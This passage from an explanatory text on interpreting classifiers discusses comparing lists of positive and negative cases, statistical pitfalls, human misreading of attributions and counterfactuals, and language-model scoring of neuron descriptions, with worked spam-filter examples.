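Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025), in *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, show the benefit of contrasting classes with photographs of dogs. They explain a class by showing six small image crops that represent the features supporting it. When they explained "Alaskan malamute" and "Siberian husky" separately, the two sets of crops looked almost the same. They then looked for features that separated malamutes from huskies, joined the new crops into one image, and gave it to the network. The score for "malamute" was 0.50, compared with 0.14 for the original crops.

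Hard negatives can make an odds ratio misleading. Suppose someone picks the 80 unflagged messages that contain "free" because they look most like spam. The word then appears in all of the negatives but only 60% of the flagged messages, so the odds ratio is zero and "free" looks like a sign of legitimate mail only because of how the negatives were chosen. The 80 messages are still useful because they prove that "free" is not enough to get a message flagged.

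One can also choose cases by their scores. Katehara, Beauxis-Aussalet and Alsallakh (2017), in *Prediction Scores as a Window into Classifier Behavior*, present Classilist, a tool that displays the scores for each class and lets users open the cases behind them. It leaves out correctly rejected cases by default. Katehara and colleagues recommend including only the borderline ones, which score above some minimum, because the obvious negatives would otherwise swamp the display.

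Cases just above and just below the threshold can show which features change a close decision, but they can miss the strongest driver. If a link always raises a message's score far above the threshold, no borderline message will contain one. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring cases would reveal the link's effect, but they are likely to differ in many other ways. A random sample from each side of the threshold is the safest starting point, and borderline cases are a useful addition.

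### Where the threshold lies

Moving the threshold changes both lists. For example, suppose a filter scores a message 0.9 if it has a link, 0.4 if it has the word "free" but no link, and 0.1 otherwise. With a threshold of 0.5, it flags the same 200 messages as before. Splitting all the messages by link would again suggest that "free" makes no difference, although the word now raises the score of a message without a link from 0.1 to 0.4. With a threshold of 0.3, the filter flags 280 messages, and "free" appears in 200 of them and in none of the other 720.

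Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) warn in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* that the choice of threshold can drastically change measurements of bias. They recommend comparing scores instead of classes. If scores are available, comparing the average score of messages without a link that do and don't contain "free" would show the effect that the 0.5 threshold hides. If the tool returns only classes, an analyst can at least report the threshold.

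### When the feature and the true label disagree

The lists should be based on the classifier's predictions, including the wrong ones. Herdt and Otero Baguer ignore true labels when they select images for a class, because leaving out the errors could remove the information needed to understand them. Lists based on true labels would describe the data instead of the classifier. Ravuru and Srivastava found a pattern of words whose odds ratio with a true label was 10, but their tests gave no clear sign that either of two trained models used it.

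Splitting by prediction doesn't fully solve this problem. If a classifier is accurate, its predicted positives are nearly the same cases as the actual positives. Any feature typical of the class will then be more common among the predicted positives, whether or not the classifier uses it. When Krause and colleagues grouped cases by prediction score in earlier work, the groups mostly reflected the structure of the data rather than how the model made its decisions.

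The most informative cases are therefore those in which the feature is present but the true label contradicts the class. For the word "free", these are the legitimate messages that contain it. If the filter flags a spam message that says "free", it may have responded to the word or to any other sign of spam. A legitimate message has fewer of those other signs. The useful comparison is between two rates:

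$$r_{\text{present}} = P(\text{flagged} \mid \text{legitimate, with "free"}),$$

$$r_{\text{absent}} = P(\text{flagged} \mid \text{legitimate, without "free"}).$$

If the filter relies on "free", the first rate should usually be higher. Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 messages are legitimate and that the filter treats them as follows:

| Legitimate messages | Flagged | Not flagged | Share flagged |
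|---|---|---|---|
| With "free" | 20 | 60 | 25% |
| Without "free" | 36 | 684 | 5% |

The filter wrongly flags legitimate messages five times as often if they contain "free". This is much stronger evidence than the original odds ratio, because it can't just reflect how often spammers use the word. It is still misleading here, because shops that write to their customers about free delivery often include a link, and the 20 flagged messages are the ones with links. Even when the true label is held fixed, other features can occur alongside the one being tested.

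Ravuru and Srivastava use this comparison as a screen before a more demanding test in which they edit the text. In their main experiment, ten features passed the screen for each of two language models, but the edits confirmed only nine for one model and six for the other.

Borkan and colleagues offer a version that doesn't depend on a threshold. In the mail example, one would repeatedly draw one legitimate message with "free" and one without it, and compare their scores:

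$$\text{gap} = \tfrac{1}{2} - P(\text{score without "free"} > \text{score with "free"}).$$

The gap is 0 if neither kind of message tends to score higher, and 0.5 if the message with "free" always scores higher. For the filter that scores messages with a link 0.9 and messages without one 0.1, the gap is 0.10 if ties count as half.

Some test sets consist mainly or entirely of such cases. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) takes a classifier that blocks harmful requests to AI systems and tests it on harmless requests that contain alarming words, such as "How can I not bomb the test at school?" A classifier that relies on the word "bomb" and ignores its meaning in this sentence will block the question.

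*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) uses a set of harmless prompts that contain words typical of attempts to hijack an AI system's instructions. A classifier called Granite wrongly flagged 2 of 113 prompts with one such word and 12 of 113 with three, which suggests that it responds to these words. Other differences between the two groups of prompts, such as length, might also contribute. Another classifier, WildGuard, wrongly flagged 1 prompt in the first group and 3 in the second, a difference that could easily be chance.

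### Searching many features

So far, the suspected feature has come from an explanation or a hunch. Searching the lists for any feature that differs is riskier. A feature that occurs in half of all inputs will appear in all of ten randomly chosen positives with probability

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10} = \tfrac{1}{1024},$$

or about once in 1,000 times. If someone considers 1,000 independent features of this kind, about one will appear in all ten positives by chance. A list of ten negatives helps a great deal, because the chance that such a feature appears in all the positives and none of the negatives is only about one in a million. Weaker differences are much easier to get by luck.

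Fisher's exact test calculates how easily luck could produce a given table, and it works even for small counts. Suppose that someone samples ten messages from each side of the mail filter and finds "free" in six of the positives and one of the negatives. The odds ratio is 13.5, as in the full pool, but the confidence interval now runs from 1.2 to 152. The test takes it as given that 7 of the 20 messages contain the word. It then works out how often a random division into two groups of ten would put at least six of those seven messages in the positive group:

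$$p = \frac{\binom{10}{6}\binom{10}{1} + \binom{10}{7}\binom{10}{0}}{\binom{20}{7}} = \frac{2220}{77520} \approx 0.029.$$

This p-value applies if one expected in advance that "free" would be more common among the positives. If a difference in either direction would have counted, the p-value doubles to 0.057.

Researchers often accept a result if its p-value is below 0.05. Testing 1,000 features that are unrelated to the classifier's predictions could then produce about 50 false discoveries. Hedderich and colleagues note that some search methods return hundreds of thousands of "significant" patterns from small data sets, and that others return millions of rules from pure noise.

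A common remedy is to limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of accepted features that are there only by chance. In 1995 the statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed a simple way to do this. One sorts the p-values of all m features from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank i for which

$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{m}\times 0.05.$$

One then accepts the features up to that rank. With 100 features, the limit is 0.0005 for the smallest p-value, 0.001 for the next and so on. Under standard assumptions, such as independent tests, this keeps the expected share of false discoveries at or below 5%. In the search by Ravuru and Srivastava, the largest p-value that passed was about 0.004. m has to include every feature tried, not only the ones that looked interesting afterwards.

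Many accepted features may be versions of the same thing, such as "free", "gift" and "free gift". PREMISE deals with this by judging patterns as a set. It accepts a new pattern only if it passes Fisher's test and also shortens the description of the whole data set, which a near-duplicate rarely does. Ravuru and Srivastava group features that tend to occur together and keep the highest-scoring one from each group. This makes the list more readable, but the program may keep "free" and discard the link. Anyone who tests the surviving feature should also test the ones it replaced.

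None of these corrections would remove "free" from the comparison of all 1,000 messages, where its p-value is practically zero. The difference would also appear in held-out messages from the same pool. These methods protect against chance differences, but not against a feature that tends to occur with links. A better check would use messages from a different source, where "free" and links don't go together.

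### What the lists can rule out and what they miss

Even one case can refute a strong claim. The 80 unflagged messages containing "free" refute the claim that the filter flags every message with that word. The 80 flagged messages without "free" refute the claim that the filter flags only messages with the word. The full counts refute the claim that "hi" distinguishes flagged messages from the rest of this pool.

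A feature found by this comparison is only a possible cause of the predictions, but a list of possible causes can be useful. Hedderich and colleagues ran PREMISE on a classifier that finds names of people, places and organisations in text and did badly on an unfamiliar collection. They took the 50 best patterns that PREMISE found, picked five sentences containing each, and trained the classifier further on those sentences. Its score on a standard measure of accuracy rose from 0.61 to 0.67, compared with 0.62 after training on randomly chosen sentences. This shows that the patterns helped identify the kinds of text that the classifier needed to learn, though it doesn't prove that they caused the errors.

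An odds ratio of 1 doesn't prove that a feature has no effect. Suppressor variables can affect predictions while appearing equally often in both lists, as can features that matter only in an exclusive-or combination. Two features can also mask each other's effects. If a spam filter raises the score for links and lowers it for known senders, and known senders include links more often than strangers do, links may be equally common in both lists.

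The comparison also misses drivers that don't appear in either list. If every message in the pool is in English, the lists can't show that the filter treats French differently. A feature that occurs in one message in 1,000 may not appear in either sample. The marking rules also limit which drivers can be found. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that their method can't find features such as topic or style, because no simple piece of code can detect them. PREMISE can represent "one of these words but not both", but it searches for this pattern only among words with related meanings, such as "color" and "colour". It would therefore be unlikely to discover that a filter flags messages with either a link or a mailing-list address but not both.

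## How people misread explanations and lists of cases

People have to think of a feature before they can count how often it appears in two lists, and most do that by looking through the cases. They may notice a pattern that is unrelated to the classifier's scores, and two people may notice different patterns in the same cases. Attribution scores and counterfactual explanations are more specific than a list of cases, but people also draw unsupported conclusions from them.

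### Groups of failures

A classifier that is accurate on average may still do badly on some kinds of input, such as stop signs in snow. Slice discovery programs look for these weaknesses by grouping similar cases that include many errors. A developer then describes what the cases in each group have in common. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested how often such descriptions are correct.

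The researchers trained an image classifier to recognise objects in everyday photographs and ran two slice discovery programs, Domino and PlaneSpot, on photographs of airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. Each program produced 20 groups of photographs. The researchers made another 20 groups by picking at random from the photographs where the classifier had missed the object. Fifteen computer science students each saw 12 groups, with 20 photographs per group, and wrote down where they thought the classifier failed, such as on photographs of broccoli on pizza. The students produced 180 hypotheses, three for each group.

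The researchers then looked for photographs that matched each hypothesis and found enough to test 136 hypotheses. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the classifier's accuracy on the matching photographs was at least 20 percentage points lower than on photographs of the same object in general.

| Source of the groups | Correct hypotheses | Photographs that matched the student's description, out of 20 |
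|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Only Domino led to significantly more correct hypotheses than random errors did. PlaneSpot's groups matched the students' descriptions as well as Domino's did, but half of the hypotheses based on them were wrong. Coherent groups were no more likely to lead to correct hypotheses. When at least 15 of a group's 20 photographs matched the description, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% for all the groups from the two programs.

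A coherent group of errors can mislead people about what caused the errors. Suppose a classifier misses 20% of all giraffes, including 20 of the 100 that stand behind trees. If a program groups those 20 photographs, anyone who looks at them will conclude that trees cause the errors. Trees make no difference, but the group leaves out the 80 photographs in which the classifier recognized a giraffe behind a tree. Johnson and colleagues suspect that existing programs often mislead users this way because their designers built them to return groups with many errors. They suggest also showing cases that contradict a user's hypothesis. Several students had asked to see more photographs for much the same reason.

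The students also disagreed with each other. Three students saw each group, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the programs' groups. For 30%, they gave three different descriptions. More than one description can be correct, since a classifier may have several weaknesses. But a developer working alone won't find out whether a colleague would describe a group differently.

### Two readings of the same faces

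Experts can disagree in the same way. In 2017 two researchers announced a classifier that predicted whether people were gay or straight from photographs on a dating website. Given one photograph of a gay person and one of a straight person, it could tell which was which 81% of the time for men and 71% for women, compared with 50% for guessing. With five photographs of each person, the figures were 91% and 83%. Everyone in the photographs was a white American.

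To find out what their classifier had learned, Kosinski and Wang averaged the faces it rated most likely to be gay and those it rated most likely to be straight. *Author Note*, their defence of the study, last updated in 2022, describes the composites. The gay men had narrower jaws, longer noses and larger foreheads than the straight men, while the lesbians had larger jaws and smaller foreheads than the straight women. Kosinski and Wang say this fits a theory that hormones before birth influence both sexual orientation and face shape, though they don't consider it proof. They also list differences in style. The lesbians wore less eye make-up than the straight women, and baseball caps were more common among straight men and lesbians.

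Two Google researchers and a Princeton psychologist drew a different conclusion from the same composites. In *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell pointed to glasses on the gay faces, eyeshadow on the straight women and heavier facial hair on the straight men. They also suggested that camera angle could explain the differences in jaws and foreheads. A camera held slightly below the face makes the chin look larger, the nose shorter and the forehead smaller. If straight men tend to photograph themselves from below, their composite will have a larger jaw even if their jaws are no larger. The nostrils were more visible in the straight men's composite than in the gay men's, as one would expect from a lower camera.

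To test the importance of style, the critics surveyed 8,000 Americans about their appearance and habits. In pairs of one straight and one lesbian woman, guessing from eyeshadow alone would identify the lesbian 63% of the time. Seven yes-or-no questions about topics such as make-up, hair length and working outdoors raised this to 70%, almost the same as the classifier's 71% from one photograph. Guessing that the taller woman was the lesbian was right only 51% of the time.

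The survey shows that style could account for the classifier's performance on women, but it doesn't show that the classifier used style. The critics gave no equivalent figure for men. Kosinski and Wang had trained a second classifier that received only the outline of the face and the positions of the eyes, nose and mouth. With five photographs of each person, it was right 85% of the time for men and 70% for women. They argued that people can't easily change the outline of their face by grooming. This answers the point about make-up well, but camera angle also changes the apparent outline.

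Kosinski and Wang add that their main classifier did about as well on Facebook photographs. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues reply that people also choose their Facebook photographs. They cite an earlier study in which human judges recognised gay men from social media photographs about 58% of the time, but only 52% when friends had posted the pictures.

A master's thesis later tested several of these explanations. Leuner (2018), in *A Replication Study*, used 20,910 photographs from dating websites, without restricting them by race or country, and trained three kinds of classifier:

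| What the classifier received | Accuracy for men | Accuracy for women |
|---|---|---|
| The face | 68% | 77% |
| Only the positions and outline of facial features | 62% | 72% |
| A heavily blurred image | 63% | 72% |

The blurred images kept little more than the main colours of the face and its background, yet they were as informative as the shape of the face. Facial structure is therefore unlikely to be the only useful signal in such photographs.

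Other results favoured Kosinski and Wang. The critics had photographed themselves in stereotypically gay and straight styles, with different glasses, make-up, facial hair and camera angles. When Leuner ran the classifiers on these portraits, the predicted orientation didn't change with style. Camera angle didn't correlate with orientation in the new data, and the classifiers still worked after Leuner controlled for glasses and facial hair. These results suggest that no one of these features explains most of the accuracy. However, the test of altered styles used only a few portraits, and the classifiers' scores may have changed even though the predicted class didn't. Leuner left open how much of the signal comes from the face and how much from presentation.

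Dawei Wang later ran tests with modified images. The title of the resulting paper, *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation* (2022), supports the critics' claim that presentation matters, but it doesn't rule out a contribution from facial structure. Kosinski and Wang count both this paper and Leuner's thesis as successful replications. That is fair for the accuracy, which was never the main point of disagreement.

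Neither side could have settled the question by looking at the composites, because an average face combines every feature that differs between the groups, whether it comes from bone, make-up or camera position. Each side noticed the differences that fitted the explanation it found plausible.

### Mug shots and judges' decisions

Economists have since developed a more careful way to find out what a model has learned from faces. In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. By law, this decision should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or be arrested again. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) trained a model on records from Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, to predict the judge's decision from the defendant's mug shot.

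Given one defendant who was jailed and one who was released, the model gave the jailed defendant the higher score only about 62.5% of the time. But judges' decisions are hard to predict from any information, and the mug shot alone accounted for between a quarter and nearly half of the predictable variation. Detention rates differed by 20.4 percentage points between the top and bottom quarters of the model's predictions, compared with only 4.8 points between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes. Ludwig and Mullainathan stress that the model predicts what judges do, not how defendants will behave.

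Age, gender, race, skin colour and four traits that psychologists had studied, such as apparent trustworthiness, together accounted for only 22.3% of the variation in the model's predictions. People who tried to guess the judges' decisions from mug shots did slightly better than chance. The model remained highly predictive even after the researchers took these guesses into account, so it was using something that people didn't readily notice.

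Asking people what differs between real mug shots with high and low scores invites false observations. Ludwig and Mullainathan explain why with a simple case where only one of many yes-or-no features affects the outcome. Suppose there are 100 such features, each present in half of all faces and independent of the others. A jailed defendant and a released one will differ on the feature that matters, but also on about 50 of the other 99. Even after three pairs, about three irrelevant features will still distinguish all three jailed defendants from all three released ones. Real faces have far more features, and judges are inconsistent, so no single feature would separate the two groups cleanly.

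The researchers therefore used a program that gradually alters a mug shot to raise or lower the model's score. This produced pairs of artificial faces that were as similar as possible except for whatever affects the score. They showed these pairs to people recruited online and asked which face the model scored as more likely to be detained. Participants earned money for correct answers and were told after each guess whether they were right. At first they did only slightly better than chance, as others had with real mug shots, but they improved quickly and were soon choosing correctly nearly 70% of the time.

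The participants then described the difference in their own words, and many named the same feature, which the researchers call "well-groomed", as opposed to unkempt or dishevelled. A separate group rated real mug shots for this feature, and the ratings correlated with the model's predictions. The researchers then made new pairs that differed in score but not in grooming. This time participants consistently described one face as wider, rounder or puffier. The researchers call this feature "heavy-faced", and it also correlated with the predictions.

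Both features were also associated with the judges' actual decisions. The detention rate was 5.5 percentage points lower for the most well-groomed quarter of defendants than for the least well-groomed quarter, and 7 points lower for the most heavy-faced quarter than for the least heavy-faced. Staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society hadn't known about either pattern.

Ludwig and Mullainathan don't claim that grooming or a heavy face causes judges to release people. They found no sign that the two features merely stand in for drug use, mental illness or poverty. They also ran an experiment in which volunteers played the role of judge and saw criminal records alongside mug shots that the researchers had randomly altered. The volunteers were more likely to jail defendants who looked less well-groomed or less heavy-faced. This is evidence of a causal effect on volunteers making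 imaginary decisions, not on judges.

The evidence about the model also doesn't establish that grooming itself drives its score. The ratings of real mug shots show only that the two are associated. An altered face may differ from its partner in several ways at once, and participants may name only the most noticeable difference. Isolating the effect of grooming would require altering grooming alone.

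### The Rorschach-test problem

Ludwig and Mullainathan worried that the faces they had altered might work like a Rorschach test, in which what someone sees in an ink blot depends more on the person than on the blot. If they had examined the faces themselves and thought of grooming, they couldn't have known whether the idea came from the model or from their own imagination.

They therefore had non-researchers name the feature, and took it as a good sign that many of them named the same one. Agreement alone is fairly weak evidence, because people share stereotypes. Many might say that a scruffy man looks likely to go to jail without learning anything from the pairs. Stereotypes are a less likely explanation for the improvement in their guesses, since a stereotype that everyone already held should have worked from the first pair. The separate raters provide another check, because a feature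 that participants had only imagined would be unlikely to correlate with the model's scores on real mug shots.

These safeguards were missing from the dispute over sexual orientation, in which the people who interpreted the composites also had theories to defend. But the safeguards have a drawback, which Ludwig and Mullainathan point out, in that their method can find only features that people can name. If a model relies on something nobody has a concept for, participants may learn to recognise it and still describe it wrongly.

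### Filling the gaps in an explanation

An attribution or a counterfactual explanation identifies the feature for the reader, but gives only part of what the reader may want to know. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would produce a different prediction, such as "with one more account, you would have been approved". It doesn't show which features mattered most. Suppose an applicant needs 50 points and has 49, of which 40 come from income. Opening an account worth one point would be enough for approval, even though income contributed far more to the score.

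In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) tested whether people notice what an explanation leaves out. They asked 200 people to read four kinds of accurate explanation of simple medical models. For each explanation, participants judged one statement it could settle and one it couldn't, answering "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation". For example, a chart of each feature's overall importance can't settle whether a higher insulin level raises the predicted risk.

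People were good at reading what some of the explanations displayed. They correctly judged 85% of statements about what was shown in a map of how two features affect the prediction, 68% for the chart of feature importance, 53% for counterfactual explanations and 50% for the model's own structure. They were much worse at recognising when an explanation didn't show enough to judge a statement. Their best result was 39%, for counterfactual explanations, while random guessing among the three answers would give 33%. People who drew an unjustified conclusion from the importance chart were also more confident than those who recognised that they couldn't tell.

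A more recent study examined how people arrive at these conclusions. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about a model that scored applications for a higher credit limit. They showed them SHAP scores, a counterfactual explanation and curves of how the score would change if one feature varied. Participants usually read the displayed information correctly, then made up rules to answer other questions:

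- Four people used SHAP scores to decide how changing a feature would affect the prediction. One reasoned that features with negative scores must be too low and should be increased. But a large debt can also have a negative score, and more debt would make things worse.
- Seven people assumed that the features in the counterfactual explanation were the most important ones.
- All nine judged a feature's importance from the shape of its curve, although a steep curve shows only how the score would respond to a change.

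Xuan and colleagues call such explanations leaky, because readers need to know details that the explanations hide to interpret them correctly. Showing all three explanations side by side didn't reliably help, even though together they contained the answer to every question. One participant ranked the features from the curves and then took the SHAP scores as confirmation that this method was valid.

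The researchers then tested a remedy on 316 people. Everyone studied either SHAP scores or curves and then took a ten-question test. Six of the questions couldn't be answered from the explanation. Some people had first practised with a chatbot that pointed out when a question was of this kind. Others had practised with a version that also supplied a different explanation that answered the question. Nobody could use the chatbot during the test.

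| Preparation | Recognised unanswerable questions, SHAP | Recognised unanswerable questions, curves |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that pointed out the limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot that also supplied another explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

People who had used the fuller version of the chatbot also did better on the questions that the explanation could answer, rising from 67.6% to 80.4% for SHAP. They therefore seem to have learned to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones, rather than just becoming readier to answer "cannot tell". They still missed more than a third of the unanswerable questions.

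### Predicting what the model will do

Another way to measure understanding is to ask people to predict the model's output. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) describes two versions of this test. In forward simulation, a person sees a new input and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input and its output, then predicts the output for a changed version of the input, which is closer to testing knowledge of driving features. Hase and Bansal measured how well people predicted before and after seeing explanations, to isolate the explanations' benefit.

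For text classifiers, none of the five kinds of explanation clearly helped people in forward simulation, according to a summary in *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021). Hase and Bansal found that people's quality ratings didn't predict how much an explanation helped in counterfactual simulation. An explanation that combined several methods was among the highest rated, but didn't noticeably improve people's predictions.

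*Explain, Edit, and Understand* also cites an experiment in which people successfully predicted a model's output from the explanation alone. Such results need careful interpretation, because an explanation can reveal the output directly. *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023) gives the example of a heat map that always highlights the top half of an image when the model detects a bird and the bottom half when it doesn't. Anyone who notices this pattern can predict every output without learning what the model uses to detect birds.

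Im and colleagues tested heat maps on people with experience in machine learning. In one task, participants decided which of two models was more likely to classify an image correctly. Both models were supposed to detect buses and trains, but the researchers had trained one on mislabelled pictures, so it detected cars, vans and trucks instead. In the other task, participants predicted whether blurring part of an image would change a sound model's prediction. Participants first studied 32 examples. Some saw heat maps only with these examples, while others also saw them during the test. The researchers included an artificial "oracle" heat map, which followed simple rules designed to point to the right answer.

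| Heat map | Choosing the better model | Predicting the effect of blurring |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad, examples only | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| GradCAM, examples only | 68.6% | 63.1% |
| Oracle, examples only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| SmoothGrad, throughout | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| GradCAM, throughout | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Oracle, throughout | 75.6% | 68.1% |

None of the differences from the first row was statistically significant. The study was small, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points on each figure, so a modest benefit is still possible. But even a heat map designed to reveal the answer didn't produce a clear benefit.

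The participants' written descriptions suggest why. Blurring an image never mattered if the model had already found no bus or train in it, and 83.3% of people without heat maps mentioned this. Only 12.5% of those with SmoothGrad or GradCAM did. Some proposed more elaborate theories, such as that the model looked for streaks of similar colour. The heat maps may have drawn their attention to details of single images rather than a simple pattern across many. In the other task, the oracle did help people describe how the models differed. Among those who saw it, 41.7% mentioned how the faulty model treated cars and other vehicles, compared with 16.7% of people without heat maps, but the people who saw the oracle did not make significantly better choices.

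### Placebo explanations

Medical researchers give some patients a placebo because people may improve for reasons unrelated to the drug. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) applied the same idea to attributions in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*. In their study, 796 people recruited online saw pairs of models that predicted Airbnb listing prices, one trained on listings in New York and the other on listings in Los Angeles. Participants had to choose the model that would be more accurate in the real world. The correct answer was the New York model because the researchers tested both models on New York listings.

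Each participant saw bar charts of the features that supposedly mattered most to each model. One group's charts showed SHAP scores. Two other groups saw the weights of a simple linear model, ridge for one group and lasso for the other, and these weights describe exactly what the model does. A fourth group saw random numbers. The researchers also used two versions of the data, one with 19 numerical features and a sparser one with eight additional features, most of them categorical.

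| Bars | Correct choices overall | Sparser data | 19 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 61.6% | 69.5% | 52.6% |
| Random | 54.8% | 60.2% | 49.5% |
| Lasso | 54.2% | 54.3% | 54.1% |
| Ridge | 50.9% | 46.7% | 55.1% |

Random bars contain no information about the models, yet people who saw them chose correctly 60.2% of the time on the sparser data. Dinu and colleagues suggest that these people ignored the bars and picked the model with the smaller displayed error on the listing they were viewing. That strategy would be right for six of the ten sparser examples and five of the ten others, close to the observed 60.2% and 49.5%. The researchers had told participants not to rely on this error alone, and they present their suggestion as a guess that needs its own experiment.

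The placebo result makes random bars a better baseline than guessing for judging the other results. On the sparser data, SHAP's 69.5% is almost 20 points above guessing but only about 9 points above random bars. The ridge weights did 13.5 points worse than random bars on the same data, even though they described their models exactly.

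## Language models that name the difference between two lists

A language model can read far more cases than a person can and describe a feature they share. Like a person, though, it can mistakenly name a feature that the positives share but many negatives also have. Researchers therefore usually divide the work between two models. One reads cases and proposes a description, and the other tries to use that description to sort new positives from new negatives.

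### Proposing and checking a difference

*Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (2022) presents an early system of this kind. The language model GPT-3 reads samples from two collections of text and completes a sentence about how one differs from the other. A random sample may not show the difference, so some prompts use only the 5% or 20% of texts that represent it best, while others draw on all the texts. GPT-3 completes the sentence twice for each of ten sets of samples at each of the three levels, producing 60 hypotheses. A second model checks the hypotheses on one text at a time, so each must be a single statement that is true or false of one text.

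*Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (2023) also starts with 60 hypotheses, many of which turn out to fit both collections equally well. A second model, used in place of human raters, judges whether each hypothesis fits each text. The system then compares the two collections' average ratings with a t-test and discards any hypothesis with a p-value above 0.001, a limit strict enough to exclude most chance differences.

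The check is more convincing on texts that the proposer has not read. *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* (2023) used the method to find which sentences made a language model better or worse at predicting recordings of people's brain activity. A second model tested each proposal on pairs of held-out sentences, one from each group.

To study a classifier, one can use its predicted positives and predicted negatives as the two collections. A hypothesis that passes still describes only an association, like the word "free" in the mail example. The second model may also misjudge some texts. Ravuru and Srivastava avoided this problem by having a language model write each candidate feature as code.

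*From Activation to Intervention* (2026) runs a similar test on features inside image models. It gives the language model GPT-5.6-Terra an explanation of a feature and two new images, and asks which image activates the feature more. The explanation can be a text description or a set of images. One version of the set contains only the images that activate the feature most, and another adds those that activate it least. The test uses five pairs of images for each of 1,000 features.

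### Treating a unit as a classifier

Most tests of machine-written descriptions concern units inside a network (neurons or sparse autoencoder features). A unit's activation on a text is a number, so counting any activation above zero as "active" makes the unit a classifier. The texts that activate it are its predicted positives, and all others are predicted negatives.

In 2023, researchers at OpenAI had GPT-4 describe about 300,000 neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL. They scored each description by simulation, in which a model uses the description to predict the neuron's activation on each word or word fragment. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), most current work follows either this approach or Delphi, a system from the research group EleutherAI. Delphi made scoring about 150 times cheaper by using open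 models and a simpler task called detection, in which a model only decides which texts activate the unit. A typical example is *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), which uses GPT-4o to sort 10 of a unit's strongest examples from 15 random ones.

Suppose that a unit fires only on plural animal names, such as "wolves" and "hens". A language model reads its strongest examples and describes it as "plural nouns". A second model then uses this description to sort 20 texts that activate the unit and 20 that don't. A common score is balanced accuracy:

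$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{share of positives accepted} + \text{share of negatives rejected}).$$

All 20 positives contain plural nouns, so the model accepts them all. If the negatives are random and 2 of them contain plural nouns, it rejects the other 18, and the balanced accuracy is (1 + 0.9)/2 = 0.95. If the negatives are hard ones that all contain other plural nouns, such as "tables", it rejects none, and the balanced accuracy is 0.5, no better than guessing.

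| Description | Positives accepted | Balanced accuracy, random negatives | Balanced accuracy, hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| "plural nouns" | 20 of 20 | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| "plural names of animals" | 20 of 20 | 1 | 1 |
| "plural names of farm animals" | 8 of 20 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

With random negatives, the description that is too broad scores almost as well as the correct one. The description that is too narrow loses points with any negatives because it misses positives. A score of 0.5 on hard negatives means that "plural nouns" can't distinguish the plural nouns that activate the unit from those that don't, although it still excludes most text.

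Two papers from November 2026 include harder negatives. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) uses texts that activate a similar unit but not the one under test. *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion* (De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) tests each description on 20 positives, 10 texts with zero activation and 10 near misses.

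De Schamphelaere's team also shows how a description can become too narrow. They trained a language model to write texts that activate a given unit as strongly as possible. When another model based its descriptions on these texts, the scorer accepted 38% of new positives, compared with 71% for descriptions based on ordinary text, though it rejected more of the negatives. The researchers attribute the gap to the written texts being too similar to one another, although choosing a more varied set didn't close it.

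### Why high scores can hide broad descriptions

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, devised two checks for scoring methods. Both start with a concept that correctly describes a unit and labels that show which inputs contain the concept. The missing-labels check randomly deletes about half of the positive labels to imitate a description that is too narrow. The extra-labels check randomly adds positive labels until there are about twice as many, to imitate a description that is too broad. A sound scoring method should give a lower score in both cases.

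The table shows how often several scores fell noticeably for real units in image and language models. Recall is the share of activating inputs that fit the unit's description. Precision is the share of inputs fitting the description that activate the unit, and F1 combines the two.

| Score | Fell with missing labels | Fell with extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
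| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% |
| Correlation, half the inputs chosen for high activation | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Correlation, ordinary sample | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |

Only five of the 18 scores, including F1 and ordinary correlation, passed both checks on real and idealised units. Balanced accuracy failed the extra-labels check, as did correlation computed on OpenAI's mixture of high-activation and random examples.

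The main reason is that most units are rarely active. Suppose the animal unit fires on 100 of 100,000 texts, and 10% of the remaining texts contain other plural nouns. The description "plural nouns" fits all 100 activating texts and 9,990 others. Its balanced accuracy is 0.95, but its precision is only 100/10,090, or about 1%, and its F1 is about 0.02.

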